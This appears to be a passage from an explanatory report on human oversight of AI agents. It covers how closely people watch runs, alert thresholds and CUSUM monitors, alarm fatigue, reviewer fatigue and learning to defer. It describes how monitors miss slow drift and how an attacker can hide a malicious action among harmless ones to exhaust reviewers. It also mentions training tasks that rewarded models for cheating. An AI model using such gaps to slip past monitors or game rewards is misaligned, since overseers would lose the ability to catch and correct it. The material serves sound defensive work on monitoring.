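Pan and colleagues also report that 74 percent of systems depend mainly on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, and it covers testing before release as well as checks in daily use, so it doesn't mean that people review three quarters of what the agents produce. At one company, the agent only suggests repairs to computer systems and engineers carry them out. Two others have an AI model rate its confidence in each result, and experts then review the low-confidence results and a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can expose mistakes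 in results with high confidence ratings.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in batches overnight. This saves staff time, but people have no immediate reason to check an agent's work when they aren't waiting for an answer. The responses date from 2025 and come largely from the researchers' professional networks, so they may describe developers who are more cautious than today's average.

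Anthropic's sample of individual actions suggests that people are less involved in more complex tasks, which have more opportunities for error. Claude judged that 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What an overseer has to know and see

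A person who is present and attentive may still not recognise a failure. At the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, researchers test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. To recognise failures, they examine the results and logs after each run rather than watching the agents continuously.

In one task, an agent has to label whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looks at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong and the labels can't be trusted. Only someone who knows how flies walk can make this check at a glance.

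To judge the labels themselves, Ryo needs to see more. The agent has to convert positions into speeds, smooth them, and count the leg as planted when its speed is below a cut-off. He accepts that a trained classifier might also work, but he can check a cut-off on a graph. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so he also needs a record of when it walked, lined up with the speeds. Even then, he can miss the one-frame error described earlier.

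The retailer's engineer could have run a similar check by placing a record for herself in the customer database. One look at its address would have shown her that the entries had shifted. She would have learned much less from a log scrolling past at 100 updates a minute. Passi and Singh find that companies often display whatever the system can easily supply, such as a running list of tool calls, although users need a few signs that they should step in. They add that a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

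*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that in 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. The error typically entered about 18 percent of the way through, which would be less than two hours into a ten-hour run. An AI model did the analysis with access to the whole record, so a person watching live would probably recognise less of this evidence.

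### What logs leave out

A log records that a user clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request. The time between the request and the click helps a little. A user who approves a long command in under a second can't have read it, but one who takes ten seconds may have read it carefully or been looking at another screen.

A turn without interruptions is just as ambiguous, because the user may have been following every step or may have been asleep. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one user recalls starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. The log would look the same if someone had stayed up to watch. Pauses between turns are also ambiguous, since the user may have been studying the agent's changes or sitting in a meeting. These pauses took up a median of 80 percent of the time in Copilot sessions with more than one turn.

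Logs can also make people look less careful than they are. A programmer may ignore the agent while it works, then read every changed line before the code is used. Anthropic can't see these reviews when customers build their own agents on its models.

The largest gap in the published figures is runs that start without a person at the keyboard, such as those started by a timer or another program. Anthropic's turn lengths and OpenAI's daily running times both leave them out, although Anthropic says they make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. The retailer's overnight job could easily be one of them. Because people set up such runs so they don't have to be there, the figures probably overstate how closely people watch agents in general.

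## Choosing when a monitor should raise an alert

If nobody is watching a run, the operator depends on a monitor and the threshold at which it raises an alert. This threshold is hard to choose because healthy and failing agents often look alike. Both run into error messages, retry commands and open unexpected files. A failing agent keeps working while the monitor waits for clearer signs.

### The threshold for a single decision

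In the simplest case, the monitor looks at one action or one finished run and either alerts or lets it pass. Let p be the probability that something has gone wrong, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Alerting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and staying silent costs p × C_miss. Alerting is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm takes five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, which is $5, and a miss costs $495. The monitor should then raise an alert once the chance of a failure reaches 1 percent, even though an alert at exactly that level has a 99 percent chance of being false.

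C_miss should include only the loss that an alert would prevent. If reviewers act correctly on only 40 percent of alerts about real failures, each of these alerts saves $198 on average instead of $495, and the threshold rises to about 2.5 percent. C_false may also include more than the reviewer's five minutes, because a false alarm can leave an agent idle and delay the review of other alerts.

The rule requires a probability of failure, but many monitors produce only a suspicion score, and a score of 20 out of 100 need not mean a 20 percent chance of failure. An operator can estimate the probability from past runs. If three of 1,000 runs with scores near 20 failed, the probability is about 0.3 percent, though an estimate based on so few failures is rough.

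### Alerting now or waiting for another step

During a run, the monitor gets another chance at every step. Waiting brings more evidence, but harm grows if the agent has already failed. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for a simple version of this problem in the 1960s, and Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, set out how it works. The model assumes that a failure is equally likely to begin at each step and that every step of delay after that costs the same. The monitor compares two expected costs:

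- alert now: λ × (1 − p)
- wait: p + the expected cost from the next step onwards

Let λ be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of one step's delay. The best policy is to alert once p reaches a fixed level. Because later costs can't be negative, that level is at most λ / (1 + λ), which equals C_false / (C_false + the cost of one step's delay). This upper limit is the threshold from the single-decision rule, with the cost of one step's delay replacing the full cost of a miss.

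The refund agent described earlier loses $9,000 an hour, or $10 a step, after it misreads a rule. If a false alarm costs $5, the monitor should alert by the time the probability of failure reaches one third. If it were checking a finished ten-hour run that nobody would look at again, a miss would lose $90,000, and the threshold would be below 0.01 percent. The threshold can be much higher during the run because the monitor checks again four seconds later, so waiting one step risks only another $10.

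If ten copies of the agent share the faulty note, each step costs $100 and the threshold is at most about 5 percent. If the next action could delete a database, waiting one step could mean losing all of it, so the monitor has to treat that action as a single decision.

How far the best level lies below the maximum depends on what the next steps would reveal. The monitor should wait for those steps if they will probably settle the question, but not if they would add almost no information, because waiting would then only add harm.

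Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule with a signal that averages 0 in normal operation and 1 after a change, with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a change was 1 percent at each step.

| Chance of an alert before anything has changed | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 steps |
| 0.56% | 13.9 steps |
| 0.056% | 18.6 steps |
| 0.00056% | 27.6 steps |

In the lower rows, each tenfold cut in false alarms adds four to five steps of delay. Subtle changes take much longer to detect. In another example, the signal's average rose only from 0 to 0.1, too little to see in a plot, and detection took around 500 steps.

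### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Shiryaev's rule requires the probability of a failure at each step, which few operators know. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure works without it. The statistician E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 for factory quality control, where the usual charts used only the latest measurement.

Suppose an agent's tool calls return an error 2 percent of the time when it is healthy and 8 percent of the time when it has gone wrong. CUSUM then works like this:

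1. After each call, calculate the evidence: the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the result is from a failing agent than from a healthy one. An error is four times as likely, so it counts as ln 4, or 1.39. A success is slightly less likely and counts as −0.06.
2. Add the evidence to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alert when the total reaches a chosen limit.

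In symbols, with W as the running total:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + evidence)

The reset keeps the total near zero while the agent is working well. Once the agent fails, the total climbs by about 0.05 nats of evidence a step on average (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit). Without the reset, an agent that worked well for five hours would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a later failure would have to cancel all of that before the failure showed.

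A monitor that runs indefinitely will raise a false alarm sooner or later, so the operator chooses how many steps should pass between false alarms on average. The limit is the logarithm of that number, and a simple approximation gives the delay:

delay ≈ ln(mean steps between false alarms) / evidence per step

For one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the limit is ln(10,000), or 9.21 nats. If a failure adds 0.05 nats of evidence per step, the total reaches the limit after about 184 steps. The refund agent takes a step every four seconds, so detection would take about 12 minutes.

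Under this formula, an operator who halves the delay by lowering the limit gets a false alarm every 100 steps instead of every 10,000. Doubling the evidence per step also halves the delay, but adds no false alarms. It is therefore usually better to give the monitor more informative input than to make it more sensitive.

The shop had five minutes, or 75 steps, to detect a failure. With the same evidence, it could meet that deadline only by accepting a false alarm about every 43 steps, or roughly every three minutes. To meet the deadline with only one false alarm per 10,000 steps, it would need about 0.12 nats of evidence per step.

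The approximation can understate the delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives firmer bounds. The mean time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the limit, while the average delay may exceed the simple formula by an amount that depends on how much the evidence varies from step to step. With the error rates above, the upper bound on the average delay is about 230 steps, or 15 minutes, though individual failures can take longer to detect.

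No other procedure does much better than CUSUM under the same assumptions. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no single rule gives the shortest delay for every moment at which a failure might begin. Lorden therefore judged rules by their worst-case delay. He showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare, and later researchers proved it exactly optimal by his criterion.

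### How agents break the assumptions

That proof assumes that observations are independent of one another, that the operator knows how both healthy and failing agents behave, and that an agent goes from healthy to failing in a single change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains why deployed language models seldom meet these assumptions. Each step depends on what came before, users adapt to earlier answers, and updates to the model or its tools change what counts as normal behavior.

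Dependence between errors can by itself make false alarms far too frequent. In the example, seven errors in a row trigger an alert, and a healthy agent would be extremely unlikely to produce them if its errors were independent. But a healthy agent can easily produce seven by retrying one harmless broken command, and the monitor then counts the same evidence seven times. It's safer to set the limit from recorded healthy runs than from the formula.

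*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested this on 2,823 agent runs. The monitors learned from healthy runs to predict each step's text, the model's uncertainty and details such as tool use, then used CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. The alert limits, also set from healthy runs, did not carry over well to other conditions. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one company's model and used it on another's, it raised false alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 88 percent of the time. An operator who switches models should therefore assume that the old limit no longer works.

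Recalibration did not always fix the monitor. When Dubey made the agents' output more random, the monitor still raised false alarms on 36 percent of healthy runs, even after recalibration for that setting. It also missed slow drift away from the goal, because each step looked much like the one before. A plausible wrong number left no trace in its data, and the monitor would probably have missed the retailer's misplaced addresses for the same reason.

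Short runs give the monitor too little time to accumulate evidence. Dubey applied it to a public collection of agent records in which 61 percent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. With an alert threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, the monitor caught about 5 percent of all failures, but it caught about half of those with at least nine steps left.

Failures that end before any alert also distort measurements of delay. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested two monitors on recorded sequences of agent tasks. One stopped 31 sequences after an average of 2.68 tasks, while 17 ended before it raised an alarm. The other stopped 25 after an average of 2.36 tasks, while 23 ended without an alarm. Comparing only the average delays would favor the second monitor, even though it stopped fewer sequences.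 A fair report of detection delay therefore includes the share of failures that the monitor never caught.

When runs are separate, an operator may prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm in each one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method called E-valuator, in which a second model scores the agent's work after every step. E-valuator calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are in an unsuccessful run than in a successful one. It raises an alert when that ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept. The chance of ever flagging a successful run is then at most α, however long the run lasts. A rate of 0.5 percent requires a ratio of 200. This guarantee also depends on knowing how the scores are distributed in successful and unsuccessful runs.

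### When failures are rare

Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts when failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, and ten of those runs fail. The monitor catches 90 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 0.5 percent of healthy runs. Each day it produces nine true alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 is real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 42 hours.

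Better detection would barely change this, because catching the tenth failure adds only one true alert. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05 percent would leave 59 alerts and about five hours of work.

At $60 an hour, the 42 hours cost about $2,500 a day, or $283 for each failure caught, which may still be good value if a typical failure costs thousands of dollars. But that calculation assumes reviewers are always available and read the 500th alert as carefully as the first.

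Few monitors have shown false alarm rates as low as 0.5 percent. Dubey tested a 2025 Google language model as a judge of agent runs. It caught 55 percent of failures and raised false alarms on about 5 percent of healthy runs, which would mean some 5,200 false alarms a day here. Current models probably do better, but the false alarm rate would have to fall tenfold to reach 0.5 percent.

Ordinary code can sometimes replace the judgement. Dubey wrote checks that recalculated an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. They caught 60 percent of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54 percent and raised 11 false alarms in the same 63. Where a task has facts that code can check, such checks are the better place to start.

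Still, 63 healthy runs without a false alarm are too few to show how a check would perform over 100,000 runs a day, because its true false alarm rate could be almost 5 percent. Another of Dubey's checks, which tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce, raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. Its true rate could still be 0.16 percent, or about 160 false alarms a day.

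### More alerts can mean slower warnings

A real alert has to wait while a reviewer deals with the false ones ahead of it. Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of the delay. Suppose one reviewer can handle 12 alerts an hour, takes them in order of arrival, and needs five minutes on average, with random variation. If alerts also arrive at random, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review, in minutes, is:

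60 / (12 − alerts per hour)

| Alerts per hour | Mean delay | One alert in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 3 hours |

At 12 alerts an hour, the queue grows without limit. The delay climbs steeply well before that, while the reviewer still has a few free minutes in each hour. It reaches one hour in the row where staff are busy 92 percent of the time, a level a manager might call efficient.

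This can make a slower monitor the better choice. Suppose the shop runs 100 refund agents at once, each with the CUSUM monitor described above. One false alarm per 10,000 steps is one every 11 hours for each agent, or nine an hour in total. Detection takes 12 minutes and the queue takes 20, so a real failure takes about 32 minutes to deal with. If the shop raises the limit to allow one false alarm per 100,000 steps, detection takes 15 minutes but the queue takes only five to six, so the total falls to about 21 minutes.

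The operator can also start from the number of false alarms a reviewer can handle. If that is six an hour across 100 agents, which together take 90,000 steps an hour, the monitor can raise one false alarm per 15,000 steps. Detecting a failure within five minutes then requires about 0.13 nats of evidence per step, but the error rates provide only 0.05. No setting of the limit can meet both the false-alarm target and the five-minute deadline, so the operator needs a more informative signal, more reviewers or a way to pause agents automatically.

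Real queues are often worse than this estimate, because alerts tend to arrive in bursts when one fault affects many agents. Putting the most suspicious alerts first helps reviewers reach obvious failures sooner, but a failure with a low suspicion score then waits longest.

### A reviewer who gets tired

The queue model assumes the reviewer is as careful at the end of a shift as at the start. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) drops that assumption and asks how many of a coding agent's actions a monitor should pass to the reviewer.

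Turan collected 125 actions, deliberately including many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest for risk from 0 to 100. Turan set a penalty of 5 points for letting through an action that needed approval, 50 for letting through one that should be blocked, and 1 for sending a safe action to a human reviewer. Sending almost everything to the reviewer gave the lowest penalty, because the monitor could avoid missing dangerous actions only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones.

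Then Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity, and after that loses two percentage points of reliability with each one, down to a minimum of 20 percent:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch 60 percent of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

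| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer catches more when shown fewer actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the monitor sent the reviewer 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions.

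This result comes from a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the assumed fatigue. Nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers, and it doesn't account for breaks. The numbers also come from a set in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. In normal use almost all actions are harmless, so the best share to send for review would probably be much lower.

Anthropic's test gives some support to the decline in reviewer reliability that Turan assumes, because the hired programmers refused a dangerous command less often as a session went on. But most of them approved it even early in the session, so Turan was probably too optimistic to treat reviewers as perfect at the start.

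Even attentive reviewers may disagree about what counts as a failure. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A company could easily employ people of both types, and its measured false alarm rate would then depend partly on who was on duty.

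### Limits from control rooms

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades, and their standards set limits on alarms per operator. The two main documents are EEMUA 191, which an association of industrial equipment users publishes and whose current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together:

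| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Split between low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | |

A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The average target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the plant respond. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, but says more research is needed to confirm these limits.

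The refinery explosion at Milford Haven in Wales in July 1994 shows what happens when alarm rates far exceed the limits. After a lightning strike upset the plant, alarms came every two to three seconds for hours, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would have needed about 46 hours to handle them.

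At one alert per ten minutes, each position staffed around the clock would handle 144 alerts a day, so the company with 509 alerts a day would need four such positions. This is only a rough guide. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its figures suit large plants with central control rooms, and someone reading an unfamiliar agent's log may well need more than ten minutes. But stopping an agent is usually a much easier decision than shutting down a refinery.

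Other parts of the industry's approach transfer more easily to agents. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to complete it before conditions get worse. An operator can therefore move an agent alert to a daily report if it gives the reader nothing to do. Companies also have to keep measuring their alarm systems, because these deteriorate as equipment and conditions change (ISA, *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit*, 2022), and agents probably change faster than refineries do.

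### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals show how people behave when most alarms mean nothing. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients at a San Francisco hospital for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in one month. Specialist nurses checked over 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms of six types. The share that were real ranged from 3.3 percent for the least accurate type to 68.7 percent for the most accurate.

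*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care Among Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care* cites research in which 85 to 99 percent of intensive-care alarms were false or clinically unimportant, and links such high rates to slower responses to real alarms. In another study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61 percent of alarms without looking into the cause. After they received written guidance on managing alarms, the figure was 53 percent. Such guidance seems to help a little, but it leaves most of the false alarms in place.

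Some of this neglect may be sensible, since a nurse who investigated every alarm would have little time for patients. But by the cost rule, an alarm that is right 3.3 percent of the time deserves a response if a miss does more than about 29 times as much harm as a false alarm, as missing a dangerous heart rhythm surely does. The nurse can't follow the rule for hundreds of alarms in a shift, because each response takes time from the next. A false alarm therefore does more harm when there are more alarms, and an operator who sets thresholds one monitor at a time will underestimate that harm.

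### Real alerts that reviewers dismiss

AI companies have the same difficulty with their own monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reviews its training environments, the simulated tasks its models train on. Some of these tasks mistakenly reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person then decides whether each flag is right.

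By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them and filter out or fix the flawed ones. In April, it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make its monitors more precise.

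Anthropic doesn't give the number of wrong dismissals or their cause. The backlog may have led to quick decisions, or the faults may have been hard to recognise. These flags also concerned training tasks, not agents in the middle of a run, where a wrong dismissal can do harm within minutes. OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June was a similar mistake.

Wrong dismissals also corrupt the figures an operator uses to set the threshold. Suppose reviewers dismiss three of the nine true alerts among the day's 509. The operator will then record six real failures and a precision of 1.2 percent, when the true figure is 1.8 percent. An operator who responds by making the monitor less sensitive will miss more failures, which will also go unrecorded.

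A second reviewer can correct the figures by rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the first decision. With three wrong dismissals among 503 each day, a daily sample of 50 would contain about two of them a week. Rechecking 50 alerts at five minutes each takes about four hours a day, which the company has to include when it calculates how many alerts its staff can handle.

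## Training agents and monitors to call for a human

An operator who sets an alert threshold by hand has to guess how reliable the agent and its reviewers are on each kind of case. A model can instead learn this from past cases. The model can be the agent itself, which then stops and calls for a human, or a separate monitor that decides which actions a person should see. Either way, the result depends on what the training penalizes and rewards. A model penalized for its own mistakes but not for using people's time will call for a human constantly, while rewarding only task completion will produce a model that hardly calls at all.

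### Learning to defer

If diagnostic software is unsure about a skin lesion, passing the case to a doctor helps only if the doctor is better at such cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this condition into training and called the method learning to defer. Earlier methods charged the model a fixed penalty for every case it passed on, as if the person taking over were equally reliable on all of them. Madras and colleagues replaced that assumption with the person's actual errors. The cost of a case is then:

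cost = (1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + c)

Here s is 1 if the model passes the case to a person and 0 if it answers the case itself, and c is the cost of the person's time. Training adjusts the model's answers and its choices of s together to minimise the total over all cases.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, asking a person costs $5, and the model is wrong 30 percent of the time on each of two kinds of case. Deciding for itself then costs an average of $30 per case. If the person is wrong on 10 percent of the first kind, asking costs an average of $15, so the model should defer. If the person is wrong on 40 percent of the second kind, asking costs an average of $45, so the model should decide for itself, even though it is equally uncertain about both kinds.

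Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train such a model by treating "defer" as one more possible answer, so an existing model needs only one extra output. When all errors are equally serious and asking carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also show why the model should learn to answer and to defer at the same time. A simple model trained to answer every case may do badly on all of them, but if it leaves the expert's best cases to the expert, it can be fitted to the rest.

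The method needs records of both the reviewer's decision and the correct decision, but an approval log contains only the reviewer's. If an operator treats past approvals as correct, reviewers will appear to make no mistakes, and the model will learn to rely on them even for the kinds of request they wrongly approve.

### Decisions in a sequence, with few people to ask

An agent's decision at one step changes what it faces at the next. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare deferring now with waiting one more step, and count the long-term consequences of both. Their model defers when:

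P(value of waiting < value of deferring now − c) > τ

The cost of the expert's time is again c, and τ is the level of risk the operator accepts. The comparison resembles the rule for alerting now or waiting, but the model also has to learn how its own next action could make things worse. It learns this from records of how clinicians treated earlier patients and what happened to them.

Joshi and colleagues assume that the clinician takes over at once. But an agent working overnight may have to wait hours for an answer, so it should ask as soon as it can foresee the question. If it can tell at 10 p.m. that it will need a decision at 3 a.m., asking at 10 could save both a phone call and several idle hours.

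The expert may also have other cases waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) add up the losses from three sources: the expert's review, cases' time in the queue, and errors in answers that nobody reviews. The model should defer to the expert when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the loss from adding another case to the queue.

Suppose an error costs $50, a review costs $5 and takes five minutes, and each minute that a case spends waiting or under review costs another $1. With nobody in the queue, deferring costs $10, so the model should defer if its chance of being wrong is above 20 percent. With four cases ahead, deferring costs $30 and the level rises to 60 percent. With eight ahead, it costs $50, and the model should never defer. (These figures leave out the delay to cases that arrive later, which would raise the levels further.)

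That last result is alarming for an agent with access to dangerous tools, because the agent would take the riskiest actions just when reviewers were busiest. The result occurs because the model could only answer or defer, whereas an agent can usually also choose not to act.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that a model gets feedback on its answers only in the cases it defers, and only after the expert has dealt with them. A model that does well at first by luck may stop deferring and never get the feedback that would reveal its errors. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows. With 50,000 queries to handle, it treats a record of three correct answers out of three as an accuracy of about 1 percent, and 100 out of 100 as about 88 percent. It therefore defers often at first and less as the evidence builds up. The proof of its efficiency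 assumes that the expert is always right, which the experiments on human approval make hard to accept.

### Execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small monitor that chooses, before each of an agent's actions, whether to allow it, ask the user, or refuse. The monitor is meant to ask when an action is acceptable in principle but its purpose or target is unclear. Most earlier monitors of this kind sorted actions only into safe and unsafe, so users had to deal with harmful and merely doubtful actions in the same way.

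To get training data, Chen and colleagues ran agents on working copies of nine business applications, including email, a password store and a health records system, and added tasks from publicly available safety tests. Two language models labelled each step using a list of fourteen warning signs and patterns, and the researchers settled disagreements. Some tasks came with a short profile of the user, so the correct label for the same action could vary. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one had approved certain routine work in advance. The final dataset had 9,203 labelled steps, of which 1,436 were used for testing.

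| Measure | Safety Sentry, familiar applications | Safety Sentry, unfamiliar email system | Claude Opus 4.7, familiar applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 91.0% | 85.4% | 72.7% |
| Asked when it should have let the action go ahead | 5.1% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Let the action go ahead when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% | 14.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7, which was not trained on these labels, was the most accurate general-purpose model in the main test. Opus made 80.8 percent of choices correctly on the email system, which Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, and Safety Sentry's lead over it shrank from 18 points to less than five. Much of that lead therefore came from familiarity with the applications. An operator who gives an agent a new tool should expect more needless questions until the monitor has learned about that tool.

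The operator can adjust how often the monitor asks without retraining it. The monitor gives each of the three choices a probability, and it refuses if refusal is the most probable. Otherwise it calculates:

share = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The monitor lets the action go ahead if the share is at least τ. With probabilities of 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, the share is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. The monitor would then ask if τ were 0.68, as in the main test, but let the action go ahead if τ were 0.50. The sum of the two error rates was lowest with τ at 0.78 for the password store and 0.38 for a customer-support system.

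Each check added 1.57 seconds to an agent step that took 3.75 seconds, so a ten-hour run would take just over 14 hours. Unnecessary questions are probably a bigger problem than the delay. With this monitor, the refund agent described earlier would slow from 900 actions an hour to about 650. If nearly all of those were harmless, a 5 percent error rate would produce about 33 unnecessary questions an hour, almost three times what one reviewer can handle at five minutes each. Routine actions may be easier to judge than those in the test, which would reduce the number.

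### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

The agent can also help with this decision by stating its confidence in each result, so that people review only the doubtful ones. How much work this saves depends on whether the agent is less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence as a percentage, and a clinician was supposed to review every answer below a chosen level.

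GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent of the questions correctly on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. For the agent and clinician together to reach 76 percent reliability with statistical confidence, the clinician had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. That is 147 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 111 for Sonnet 5 in the 375 cases that Chatrath and colleagues kept for the final test.

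The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Between a right answer and a wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. An operator who picks an agent by its benchmark score may therefore get one whose errors are harder to find.

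Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in the half of the cases used to set the cut-offs. No cut-off between those values met the target, so a clinician would have had to review every answer to reach it. Coarse values also make any single comparison unreliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model, but its nearest usable cut-off far exceeded the target and sent 61.9 percent of answers to review.

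No clinicians took part in the test, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time and calculated how far this could fall before each system missed the target. The minimum was 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment, people who checked finished web searches were right 73 to 77 percent of the time. If clinicians did no better, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target, but GPT-5.4 would not.

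### When asking pays

An agent that learns by trial and reward will ask only if asking earns more than carrying on. Suppose a correct result earns 10 points. The agent is 60 percent likely to have understood its instructions, and an answer from the user would raise this to 90 percent. Four ways of scoring the run lead to very different behaviour:

| Scoring | Expected points for carrying on | Expected points for asking | Asking pays if the agent's chance of being right is below |
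|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers, so a question ends the run with 0 points | 6 | 0 | Asking never pays |
| A question costs 5 points and a wrong result costs nothing | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| A question costs 5 points and a wrong result costs 20 | −2 | 2 | 73% |
| A question is free and a wrong result costs 20 points | −2 | 7 | 90% |

Whenever someone answers, asking pays if:

(chance of being right after the answer − chance now) × (reward for a correct result + penalty for a wrong one) > cost of the question

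In the first row, the agent earns points only for finishing, so its best strategy is to guess even when it has a 1 percent chance of being right. In the second row, the penalty for questions trains the agent to carry on without asking, even when it is as likely to be wrong as right. With no penalty, the agent asks too often, because it will ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure. A sensible penalty reflects the staff time and delay a question causes, measured on the same scale as the harm from a wrong result.

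The calculation also assumes that the agent can use the answer. *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, notes that human advice is often unstructured and unreliable. Its method trains an agent to consult an expert as it would use a tool and turn the advice into a plan it can carry out.

### Tasks with no accepted way to give up

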